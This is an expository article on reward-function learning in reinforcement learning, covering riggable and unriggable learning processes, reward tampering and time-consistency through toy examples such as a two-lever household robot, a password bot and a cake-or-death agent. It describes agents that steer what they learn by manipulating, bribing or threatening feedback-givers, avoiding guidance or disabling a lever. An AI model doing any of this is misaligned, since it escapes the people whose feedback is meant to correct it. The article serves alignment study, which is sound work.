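# Learning a reward function from observation, and how an agent can steer what it learns

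## Agents that learn what to optimise while they act

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it settles on behaviour that brings in more reward. The reward function, the rule that turns situations into rewards, defines the task. In chess, the rule can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent may have to discover this rule by trial and error, but a designer wrote it beforehand, and in the textbook case the agent's actions cannot change it.

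Some agents start without a reward function and infer one from what people show them, tell them or approve of. They begin to act before they have finished learning it, so their actions affect the evidence they see and can affect the goal they learn. Since about 2011, a small group of researchers has worked out when such an agent gains by steering its learning towards an easier goal, and which designs remove that gain.

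### Why designers let an agent infer its reward

Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a standard textbook example, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers usually work. They start with a simple proxy, watch the agent find some easy behaviour that scores well on it, add a requirement and try again. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users understanding their own task only implicitly, as when someone can tell a tidy room from an untidy one but can't write a formula for the difference.

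The alternative is to learn the reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of somebody's behaviour, assumes it was at least roughly optimal, and works back to the reward function that would explain it. Other methods use people's answers to questions or their ratings of what the agent has done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add two cautions about learning by watching. A robot that sees a person reach for coffee every morning should aim to serve that person's reward function, rather than come to want coffee itself. An expert who makes coffee silently also teaches less well than one who explains the steps, points out where the spare coffee is and lets the robot try.

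Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. Some early methods picked one by a rule of thumb. Bayesian versions keep a set of candidates and assign a probability to each.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot finishes learning before it starts optimising. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot cannot see. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot, working alone, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The mixed batch is always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below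 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. All its evidence about θ arrives before it acts, so it has every reason to estimate θ well but no way to influence what it learns.

The drawback of finishing the reward function before the agent starts work is that it cannot respond to tricks the agent discovers later. With continuing feedback, which Everitt and Hutter call online reward modelling, a user can object when the agent scores well but serves them badly, and the reward function changes. But this makes the person's feedback an optimisation "target", as Armstrong and colleagues put it. If one answer would let the agent get more reward than another, the agent has a reason to get that answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways a capable agent that learns by asking questions might do this. It could put certain questions to certain people, wait until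 a respondent is tired, or use leading or ambiguous wording. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

Armstrong has compared the change to a read-only reference list becoming editable. An agent that is unsure what is right can look it up in the list. It can only read a read-only list, but if it can also write on the list, or if the "list" is a programmer it can talk to, editing may earn it more reward than looking. A list that starts out read-only may become editable once the agent is more powerful.

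A small increase in an agent's options can let it control what it was meant to learn. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018), Armstrong describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only check passwords, or send one fixed message asking for them, it learns whether each user knows the password. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them in.

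An agent can exploit such an effect only if it foresees it or discovers it by chance in training. In the formal work, the agent has this foresight. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it knows the causal structure of its situation and all the relevant probabilities. Everitt and Hutter similarly study incentives because these indicate how agents will behave in the limit of increasing capability. They concede that a real system's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, data and random seeds. One reader of Armstrong's post *Reward function learning* (2018) proposed avoiding the problem with an architecture that separates value learning from action, so that the agent never models how its actions change the feedback. Armstrong replied that this arrangement is still a rule for turning experience into beliefs about the goal, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to be a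 good one.

### Terms and origins

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways of getting reward without doing the task. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function, as the vacuum robot does when it dumps its dirt. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward signal, the number it actually receives. It might rewrite the program that computes the reward, manipulate the people whose feedback trains that program, or glue a picture in front of its camera so that the job looks done. "Wireheading" is a looser term. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates several of its uses, including gaming and falsifying inputs, and Armstrong extends it to any case in which an agent's actions affect what it is supposed to be learning about.

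Usage varies beyond that. Everitt and Hutter group gaming and tampering together as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "gaming" in its title but "hacking" in its abstract, which defines hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward function. People who work on language models also call it reward hacking when a model cheats on a task described in the user's prompt, whether or not any reward in training encouraged the cheating. In February 2018, Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes* called a learning process "biased" if its expected result depends on the agent's policy. By April he had switched to "riggable", because "bias" already had too many other uses.

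The idea of an agent that learns its goal while it acts goes back at least to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey argued that very capable agents which maximise reward will often have goals that conflict with people's, and proposed value learners instead. A value learner starts without knowing its utility function (a score for how things turn out), but is told what counts as evidence about it. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that carries a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. When it finds out, it adopts the goal of flying to that place.

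Armstrong's 2015 paper described how this kind of learning can give an agent a motive to avoid guidance. In the paper's example, an agent considers it equally likely that cake or death is the right thing to produce. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask for guidance first. If the agent foresees that the answer will be "cake", it expects more value from not asking, because three deaths at half weight count for 1.5, while one cake that it knows to be right counts for 1.

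In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The reward parameter is set before either of them moves and stays constant, so the robot can learn it but cannot change it. Armstrong and Jan Leike addressed the harder case the same year, in a paper for a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) describes it as a paper about the incentives of an agent that learns about its reward function while maximising the reward. Armstrong presented a general formalism, developed with Leike and Laurent Orseau, in the post *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (2017), and explored its consequences in the posts of 2018. One of these, *Reward function learning*,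 already defines an uninfluenceable learning process as one that only gathers evidence about facts of the environment that determine the reward function. The 2020 paper, with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, gives the full theory, with proofs and some small experiments.

### Notation

An example from *Reward function learning*, a household robot, can illustrate the few symbols the theory needs. The robot can cook or wash. Its owner is in another room and will tell it which to do if it goes there.

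In each of n rounds, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. The sequence so far is a **history**, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…, which is complete after n rounds. "Enter the owner's room, hear 'cook', enter the kitchen, find two pizzas" is a history of length two. A **policy**, π, gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for each history. "Visit the owner first, then obey" is a policy.

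An **environment**, μ, gives the probabilities of the next observation after each history and action. A house whose owner wants cooking is one environment, and the same house with an owner who wants washing is another. The agent does not know which of them it is in, so it starts from a **prior**, ξ, which is a probability for each possible environment; here, one half each. A policy and an environment together determine how likely any history is. One multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for each observation:

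P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) × P(o₁ | a₁, μ) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ) × …

As observations come in, the agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule:

P(μ | h, ξ) = P(h | μ) × P(μ | ξ) / P(h | ξ)

P(h | μ) is the probability that μ assigns to the observations in h, given the actions in h. When the robot hears "cook", the probability of the washing house drops to zero.

A **reward function**, R, gives each complete history a score. The robot has two candidates, one that scores cooking and one that scores washing. Armstrong and colleagues score whole histories because this makes the results easier to see, and they note that the results also hold for step-by-step rewards. Everitt and Hutter instead attach rewards to single states, and Armstrong's 2017 post attaches them to single observations.

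The last piece is the **learning process** ρ, a rule that uses a complete history to assign a probability to each candidate reward function. P(R | h, ρ) is the probability it assigns to R after history h. If the owner says "cook" in h, the cooking function gets probability 1. If the robot never visited the owner, each function stays at one half.

This definition is very broad. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* applies it to question-and-answer sessions, cooperative learning and plain observation of human behaviour, since all of these end with a probability for each candidate reward function. It also admits rules that hardly anyone would call learning. In Armstrong's simplest example, from *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an agent chooses between two actions, and its choice determines which reward function is correct. This is a valid ρ because ρ may depend on any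 part of the history, including the agent's own actions.

### The parents example

Armstrong and colleagues use one example throughout their 2020 paper. A child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor, and asks one parent for advice. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts the first answer it hears.

There is a single round, so n = 1. The actions are M (ask the mother) and F (ask the father), the observations are B ("banker") and D ("doctor"), and the only possible histories are MB, MD, FB and FD. The candidate reward functions are R_B for banking and R_D for medicine. Banking is the easier career to score well in, so R_B gives 10 on every history and R_D gives 1 on every history. The learning process is

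P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1

P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

with probability 0 for the other career in each case. What remains is the environment. There are four possible worlds, which take their names from the answers the parents would give, the mother's first.

| World | If the child asks its mother | If the child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| BB | banker, 10 | banker, 10 |
| BD | banker, 10 | doctor, 1 |
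| DB | doctor, 1 | banker, 10 |
| DD | doctor, 1 | doctor, 1 |

Each number is a score under the reward function the child ends up with. It does not mean that a banker's life is ten times as good as a doctor's by some common standard.

Suppose the child considers all four worlds equally likely, asks its mother and hears "banker". Bayes' rule eliminates DB and DD and leaves BB and BD with probability one half each. The child is now certain of its reward function but doesn't know whether it lives in BB or in BD, where its father would have given the other answer. The learning process chooses a career based on the answer, which depends on both the world and the parent the child asked. How much the choice of parent matters depends on the prior. It makes no difference if the child knows only that its parents agree, but it determines the child's career if the child already knows that it lives in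 BD.

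## How expected reward is calculated before the reward function is known

An agent with one fixed reward function can compare policies by averaging the total reward over the complete histories each policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent is still learning its reward function, each candidate function can give a different total for the same history. For example, a household robot that finishes with two cooked pizzas and a muddy floor has done well if the reward is for cooking and badly if it is for cleaning.

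To compare policies, an agent that is unsure of its reward function needs a rule for combining the candidate reward functions. The rule must specify whether to use the agent's current beliefs about the candidates, the beliefs it will hold when it earns each reward, or the beliefs it will hold at the end. It must also specify whether reward already earned still counts. The formulas for the possible rules differ by only a subscript or two, but they lead to very different behaviour.

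### The value function

Armstrong and colleagues use the beliefs the agent will hold at the end. They define the value of a policy as the expected reward under the reward function that the agent ultimately learns. If h is the history so far, and rewards arrive step by step, the value of following policy π from there is

V(h, π) = Σ P(hₙ | h, π, ξ) × Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × [R(h₁) + R(h₂) + … + R(hₙ)]

The first sum runs over all complete histories hₙ, and the second over all candidate reward functions R. The symbol hᵢ stands for the first i rounds of hₙ, so R(hᵢ) is the reward that R gives at step i.

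The first factor is the probability that the full episode will be hₙ, given the history h so far, the policy and the prior. It is zero for any hₙ that does not begin with h. The second factor is the weight that the learning process ρ gives to R given all of hₙ, including the steps the agent has not reached yet. The bracket is the total reward that R gives over the whole episode, counted from step 1 even if the agent is already at step 50.

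The parents example has only one step. If all four worlds are equally likely and the child asks its mother, there is a 50% chance of a history where she says "banker", which scores 10, and a 50% chance of one where she says "doctor", which scores 1. The value is 5.5, and asking the father gives the same value. Armstrong had used the same double sum in 2015, with possible worlds in place of histories and utility functions in place of reward functions.

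The formula weights rewards by beliefs the agent does not yet have, and it includes past rewards, which the agent can seemingly no longer affect. These features may look odd. A small example shows what goes wrong without them.

### A robot with two levers

Suppose that the household robot has no owner to ask, and that two levers set its reward function instead.

The robot starts in the middle of a six-square house. The room to the north has two uncooked pizzas, and the room to the south has one mud splatter. The "wash" lever is one square to the west, and the "cook" lever is two squares to the east. The robot moves one square per turn. When it enters a room, it immediately cooks or washes whatever it finds there, and when it enters a lever's square, it sets that lever. If it walks into a wall, it switches off and the episode ends.

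The cooking function gives 1/2 for each pizza cooked, and the washing function gives 1/2 for the mud. Both subtract 1/20 for every active turn except the one in which the robot switches off. A robot that knew its job was cooking would go north and stop, for a reward of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If it knew its job was washing, it would go south and stop, for a reward of 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45.

The learning process goes by the lever that the robot touched last. If that was the "cook" lever, the cooking function has probability 1, and if it was the "wash" lever, the washing function does. If the robot has touched neither, each function stays at one half. The value function then ranks some of the robot's plans as follows, with N, S, E and W for the moves:

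| Plan | Moves | Active turns | Final weight on cooking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, set "cook", stop | N S E E E | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Set "cook", cook, stop | E E W W N N | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cook, wash, stop | N S S S | 3 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Cook, stop | N N | 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Wash, set "wash", stop | S N W W | 3 | 0 | 0.35 |

The best plan is to cook both pizzas, walk to the "cook" lever and then switch off, which gives an expected reward of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The walk produces no more pizzas, and its three extra turns reduce the reward by 0.15. But it raises the weight on cooking from 1/2 to 1, so the two pizzas already cooked count for 1 instead of 1/2. The robot gains 0.35 compared with switching off right after cooking.

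This makes the agent harder to train. When the robot cooks, its estimate is still split evenly, so the step seems to earn 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45. After the robot sets the lever, the reward for that same step becomes 0.95. Q-learning, a standard method that updates an action's estimated value from the reward that immediately follows it, would record the wrong value. The agent has to wait until the episode ends to calculate each step's reward.

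### Counting only the reward still to come

Agents in reinforcement learning normally ignore the reward they have already received. This does no harm when the reward function is fixed, because past reward is then the same whatever the agent does next. But the robot's past reward depends on what it does next, because the lever it touches at the end determines how much reward its earlier cooking earned.

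Suppose the sum in the bracket starts at the next step instead of at step 1. At the start there is no past to leave out, so the robot makes the same plan as before, worth 0.8. It cooks and steps back to the middle of the house. Walking to the "cook" lever would now only lose it reward for the turns it takes, because the sum no longer counts the pizzas it has cooked and there are no others to cook. The mud still needs washing, and the robot can expect 1/2 − 3/20 = 0.35 of further reward by washing it and setting the "wash" lever, in either order, so it abandons its original plan.

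If the robot washes first, it changes its plan a second time. Once the mud is gone, it gains nothing from the "wash" lever either, so it switches off. Because it has touched no lever, both reward functions keep half the weight, and the total for the episode is (1 + 1/2)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6. If the robot goes to the lever first, it carries out its new plan but does worse. Washing is now its only goal, so the pizzas count for nothing and the total is 1/2 − 5/20 = 0.25.

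A robot that foresees this can restrict its later choices. It first washes the mud, even though its final reward function will give nothing for washing, because this removes the later incentive to set the "wash" lever. Then it sets the "cook" lever before cooking, because it knows it wouldn't do so afterwards, and goes back to cook. This takes seven active turns and earns 1 − 7/20 = 0.65. Skipping the washing would save two turns and earn 0.75, but only if the robot stopped after cooking the pizzas. It wouldn't stop, because it would then count only future reward, and with the mud still there it could gain another 0.3 by switching its goal to washing.

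### Time-consistency

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies this property in agents that weight rewards by how far off they are. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days have passed, they choose $100 that day over $110 the next.

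In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent that looks only two steps ahead can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one turn, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. On every turn it plans to collect on the next one, so it never collects anything.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as opponents in a game and choose the best plan that they will carry out. The foresighted robot does this when it settles for 0.65. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a payoff it values at 8 or continue along a path that might be worth 9. If it continued, its next self, with different weights, would make a choice worth only 5 by the agent's present standard, so the agent takes the 8. Such games can have several solutions with different payoffs, which Lattimore and Hutter consider a further reason to use a time-consistent standard from the beginning.

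They also prove that a discounting scheme is time-consistent exactly when the weights used at any later time are the original weights multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the value of every plan still available by the same constant does not change which plan is best, and neither does adding the same amount to each.

The full value function passes the test because it gives each complete history a single number, the weighted total over the candidates, which is the same whenever the agent calculates it. The value at the start is the average of these numbers over all histories the policy might produce, and the value at a later point is the average over those still possible. If a change of plan at that later point raised the later average, it would also have raised the average at the start, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

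Dropping past reward breaks the argument because past reward depends on the final weights, which the robot can still change by walking to a lever. If the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of its learning, the dropped part is a constant, and the two formulas rank future actions the same way.

### Judging by the current estimate

Another possible change keeps past reward in the sum but weights all reward by the agent's current beliefs, replacing P(R | hₙ, ρ) with P(R | h, ρ) in the formula. This rule might seem more sensible, since an agent can't use beliefs it hasn't formed yet.

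In the house as described, the change looks like an improvement. The robot gives each function half the weight, has no reason to pull a lever, does both jobs and stops, for 0.6. But the change causes trouble if the levers move into the work rooms, so that entering the pizza room also sets "cook" and entering the mud room also sets "wash". The robot still plans to do both jobs for 0.6. It goes north, cooks, and immediately becomes certain that cooking is right. Washing the mud is now worthless to it, so it switches off. It has earned 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45 by its initial standard but 0.95 by its new one, so it is now satisfied with an outcome it would initially have wanted to prevent. If it had gone south first, it would have stopped after washing, with only 0.2 by the initial standard.

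The inconsistency makes the agent resist learning. A robot that predicted the jump would gain, by its initial standard, from disconnecting the lever in the pizza room before going in. It would do so even if this used up turns, as long as it took fewer than three.

Armstrong's cake-or-death agent has the same fault in its "naive" version, in which it cannot predict the answer to its question. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, and if it hears "death", it will cause three deaths. Its present values give equal weight to cake and death, so it values those outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Under the full formula, the agent evaluates each outcome by the values it will hold after hearing the answer. The outcomes are then worth 1 and 3, an average of 2, so the agent asks.

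Armstrong traces the mistake to one small substitution. The faulty formula uses the probability that a utility function is right given only the present evidence and the next action, instead of the probability that it is right in a given possible world. He warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. The same problems arise when an agent counts only future reward and judges it by the current estimate, which may be the most natural thing to program.

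*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to rewrite its own goals is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and evaluates them by its current utility function. This safeguard treats a change of goal as damage, but when an agent is supposed to receive instructions while it works, an instruction may itself be a change of goal.

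### Scoring each step by the estimate held at that step

A third variant lets the weights vary within the episode. It weights the reward at step i by the agent's beliefs at step i, using P(R | hᵢ, ρ) instead of P(R | hₙ, ρ). Nothing that happens later can then change the value of a reward the agent has already earned.

With the levers back in their original places, the robot's best plan is now to do both jobs. It goes east to set "cook", returns and cooks the pizzas for the full reward of 1. Then it goes west to set "wash", returns and cleans up the mud for the full 1/2. The nine active turns subtract 9/20, leaving 1.05, which is more than the 0.95 available to a robot that knew from the start that its job was to cook. The robot also earns 1.05 if it washes first and cooks second, setting the matching lever before each job.

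This agent is time-consistent. The reward for each step depends only on the history up to that step, so the rule amounts to an ordinary reward function fixed in advance, and the robot never has reason to change its plan. But it is hard to call this learning, because the robot sets its belief to whichever task it is about to do well, collects the reward, and then sets its belief again. The full value function, by contrast, gives the tour that ends on "wash" a value of only 1/2 − 9/20 = 0.05, because the pizzas no longer count, and gives the tour that ends on "cook" a value of 0.55.

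Time-consistency therefore rules out two of the three alternatives, leaving only the strangest, which uses the complete history. The complete history is also the agent's best evidence about its task, because it contains all the evidence the agent will ever have. If the last observation reveals that the task was washing, then the task was washing all along, even while the agent was working on the pizzas. This reasoning holds only if the observation reveals what the task already was.

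A similar choice arises when the reward function belongs to a person and changes over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of scoring a system's behaviour in that case. One, which corresponds to the full value function, scores the whole course of events by the person's final reward function. This is appealing because people's judgements generally improve with hindsight. Another scores each moment by the person's reward function at that moment, as the robot on its long tour does. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. A third uses the person's initial reward function throughout, which could lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown.

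All eight have weaknesses. The most obvious is in the version that judges by the person's final views, which Carroll and colleagues say gives "carte blanche" for influence because the person's earlier views drop out of the calculation. Their setting differs from the robot's in that the person's actual reward function changes, rather than the agent's estimate of it. But the same weakness appears in the robot's setting, as the walk to the "cook" lever shows.

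### Why the correct formula still pays for pulling the lever

The formula for the full value function is correct given the learning process it uses, even though it favors that walk. The learning process treats the lever's position as the truth about the robot's task. Under that premise, a robot that sets the lever to "cook" makes cooking its task, so its earlier cooking counts in full.

One can check this by changing the learning process and keeping the formula the same. In the new version, the owner is back in the house, on the square where the "cook" lever stood. The owner has already chosen cooking or washing, with equal probability, and will tell the robot which if it comes by. The best plan before was to cook, walk east and stop. With that plan, the robot now hears "cook" half the time and earns 0.8. The other half, it hears "wash", gets no reward for the pizzas, and earns −0.2. The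 plan is worth 0.3 on average, less than the 0.45 for cooking and stopping at once. The walk still takes three turns, but it no longer has any benefit, because going to the owner cannot make "cook" the more likely answer.

The numbers alone do not reveal the fault. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the weighted total over the candidates is itself a reward function:

R^ρ(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hₙ)

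Here R(hₙ) is the total reward that R gives the complete history. An agent with R^ρ as its fixed reward function would behave exactly like the learning agent. For example, if an owner wants the pizzas cooked and also wants the "cook" lever down at the end of the day, a robot that cooks and then walks to the lever serves that owner perfectly. The same behaviour is a failure only if the robot was supposed to find out what its owner wanted. Since R^ρ does not show whether the agent can steer the learning process behind it, Armstrong and colleagues judge the process rather than the resulting reward function or behaviour.

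A learning process can look like ordinary updating and still let the agent influence what it learns. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the 2020 paper, describes a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. In an hour, an agent will have a few minutes with the coin, and it wants to know which side will be showing an hour after that. A sensible agent starts at one half for each side and then goes by whatever it last saw, which looks like a prior and an update rule. But the agent can also turn the coin over, and its last observation will still be correct. The prior and the rule are the same whether the agent only looks at the coin or sets it.

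With the full formula, the cake-or-death agent asks for guidance as long as it cannot predict the answer, but prefers not to ask once it foresees that the answer will be "cake". Armstrong calls this the "sophisticated" version of the problem because correcting the formula does not remove it. If cake had been the easier option, the agent would have wanted to ask, and would have given up some utility to have the answer confirmed.

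The broad definition of a learning process covers all of these cases, so *Learning and manipulating learning* considers reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved processes. It keeps the broad usage because people generally count "ask your programmer" as learning, and an agent can steer that process too.

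## Learning processes that the agent's actions can push in one direction

Suppose the child in the parents example already knows that it lives in world BD, where its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". The child asks its mother, because that gives it the banking function R_B and a score of 10, while asking its father would give it the medicine function R_D and a score of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, and remark that it is not really learning because the child picks its career by picking whom to ask.

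### The definition

The definition compares average reward functions, so it needs a way to average them. *Probabilities, weights, sums*, a short forum post from 2020, explains why the average makes sense. Suppose an agent gives R₁ and R₂ a probability of one half each, and will learn nothing more about which is right. It should then act exactly as if its reward function were ½R₁ + ½R₂. Once learning is over, probabilities work as weights. After a complete history hₙ, the agent's average reward function is

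e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R

with the sum running over the candidates. This is a function, so it can score any history, including histories that did not happen.

A learning process is **unriggable** if, from every history h, the expected value of this function,

Σ P(hₙ | h, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. If two policies give different results, the process is **riggable**. An informal version in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* is that the agent can't push the expected probability of a value in a particular direction.

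Whether a learning process is riggable depends on what the agent knows. If the agent knows it is in world BD, asking the mother gives R_B and asking the father gives R_D, so the process is riggable. If all four worlds are equally likely, asking either parent gives ½R_B + ½R_D, and the same process is unriggable. If the agent knows only that the father would say "doctor", the process is again riggable, because asking him gives R_D for certain while asking the mother still gives the even mixture.

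In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with treatment effects in statistics. A process is unriggable if the agent's decision has zero average effect on the reward function. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half by the same amount has zero average effect. Similarly, when all four worlds are equally likely, the choice of parent has large but opposite effects in BD and DB, which cancel.

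Armstrong's 2018 posts use a slightly stricter condition, which requires the expected final probability of each candidate to be the same for every policy. The two conditions are equivalent if there are only two candidates. With more candidates, different probabilities can produce the same average reward function, which matters for one of the results below.

### Conservation of expected evidence

For an unriggable process, the agent also has a well-defined estimate partway through an episode. It is the expected value of e(hₙ) from that point, which is the same whatever the agent plans to do. Call this e(h). Now let the agent take any action a and receive an observation o. Averaged over the possible observations, the new estimate equals the old one:

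Σ P(o | ha, ξ) × e(hao) = e(h)

This follows because taking action a and then continuing is itself a policy, and every policy has the same expected result. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has no expected gain or loss on any bet.

Ordinary beliefs behave the same way. Yudkowsky, in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule in one line. If H is a hypothesis and E is something one might observe, then

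P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is the belief one holds now, and the right-hand side is the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing the evidence. One can still predict which way a belief will probably move, but the less likely evidence must then be stronger and move the belief further the other way. For example, someone who is 90% sure of a theory might expect, with 90% probability, a test result that raises their confidence to 99%. The other result must then lower it to 9%, because 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9.

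The rule covers whole distributions as well as single probabilities. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an example in which an analyst's prior for an unknown success rate is beta(2,2), a bell-like distribution centred on 1/2. Two future trials will produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, after which the analyst's mean estimate of the rate would be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 respectively. Weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, these estimates average 1/2, and the three updated distributions average to exactly the original one.

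Yudkowsky's example of a broken rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the reasoning of the trials in 1631. The court took the accused's fear in prison as proof of her guilt. It also took a lack of fear as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be innocent, so its belief in her guilt rose either way.

A reasoner who follows the probability calculus always satisfies conservation, but for a learning process it is an extra requirement, because ρ can be any rule that turns histories into probabilities. *Learning and manipulating learning* applies the requirement to a tossed coin that determines an agent's reward function. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal chances. If it doesn't look, it continues to give each function a probability of one half. The average probability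 of each function is the same in both cases, although looking leaves the agent better informed. An agent that can set the coin to heads can move the probability of the heads function to 1, which violates conservation. An unriggable learner can therefore choose how much to learn but cannot influence the average result.

A more cautious-looking procedure in the same post also fails. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can consult two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. It tries to work out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer once it is sure. If it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", but death would be easier to provide, it gains by never becoming quite sure, or by forcing the red guard to say "death" before it becomes sure. The AI can do this because the procedure doesn't use the answer it can already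 predict, which leaves it time to interfere.

To be unriggable, a learning process must conserve expected evidence and also be independent of the agent's policy. *Reward function learning* considers a process that meets only the first condition, because it updates on predictions immediately. In the house with two levers, a robot that plans to walk to the "cook" lever would already be certain that its job is cooking. The estimate obeys conservation under each plan, because observations that the robot has foreseen don't change it. But the estimate depends on the plan, so the robot still chooses its reward function by choosing what to do.

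### The password bot

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that admits users who know the password "Fidelio". Suppose that one newcomer in ten knows it. If the bot sends each newcomer a fixed message asking for the password, its estimate that the newcomer is entitled to enter rises to 1 for one newcomer in ten and falls to 0 for the rest, so the average stays at 0.1. If the bot can write its own messages, it can send the word "Fidelio", and the estimate rises to 1 every time, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

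Armstrong draws the situation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow runs from the bot's action to the fact it is trying to learn, whether the user knows the password, with free messages but not with the fixed message. Armstrong considers value-learning systems especially vulnerable to this problem, because something that looks like a fact to be discovered actually depends on the agent.

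A reader replied that this is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it, and that the designer had chosen a poor measure, since "knows the password" was only a stand-in for "has permission". That is fair, but the stand-in worked well enough while only people with permission were given the password, and it was the bot's own messages that made it unreliable.

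### How much the agent gains by pushing

Being able to steer the learning does not always pay. A graph in *Rigged reward learning* separates the gain from steering from the ordinary gain from information, and the household robot can supply numbers for it. Let q be the probability that the robot's job is cooking, and suppose for the moment that the robot will never learn anything more. Its three sensible plans are then worth the following:

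- cook and stop: q − 0.05
- wash and stop: (1 − q)/2 − 0.05
- do both jobs and stop: (1 + q)/2 − 0.15

At q = 1/2, the best of these is to do both jobs, which gives 0.6. At q = 1, the best is to cook and stop, which gives 0.95, and at q = 0, the best is to wash and stop, which gives 0.45.

If someone told the robot its true job at once and without penalty, it would get 0.95 half the time and 0.45 the other half, an average of 0.7. Honest information therefore raises its average by 0.1. If the robot could instead set q to 1 without penalty, it would get 0.95, a gain of 0.35.

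Plotted against q, the best value forms a curve that sags below the straight line joining its ends. The height of the line above the curve is the incentive to learn, and the shape of the curve gives the incentive to rig. If the curve is a straight line, the robot gains nothing by learning. If that line is also horizontal, the robot gains nothing by rigging either, because the best value is the same for every estimate of its job.

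### Giving up reward under every candidate

An agent that is unsure of its goal often has to accept a loss under one candidate reward function to gain under another, but a riggable learner can accept a loss under all of them. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy π′ **sacrifices reward with certainty** to a policy π, from some history onward, if every outcome possible under π scores higher than every outcome possible under π′ for each reward function to which the learning process could give any weight.

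Their example adds to world BD a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, under both reward functions. Asking the father is now better for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks its mother, because it then scores itself as a banker and gets 9, whereas if it asked its father it would score itself as a doctor and get 1. It would keep asking her until the penalty reached 9.

The robot with two levers does the same when it cooks, walks to the "cook" lever and then switches off. It would score higher by switching off right after cooking, whichever job it really had.

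| Policy | Score under R_B or cooking | Score under R_D or washing | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child asks its mother (penalty 1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
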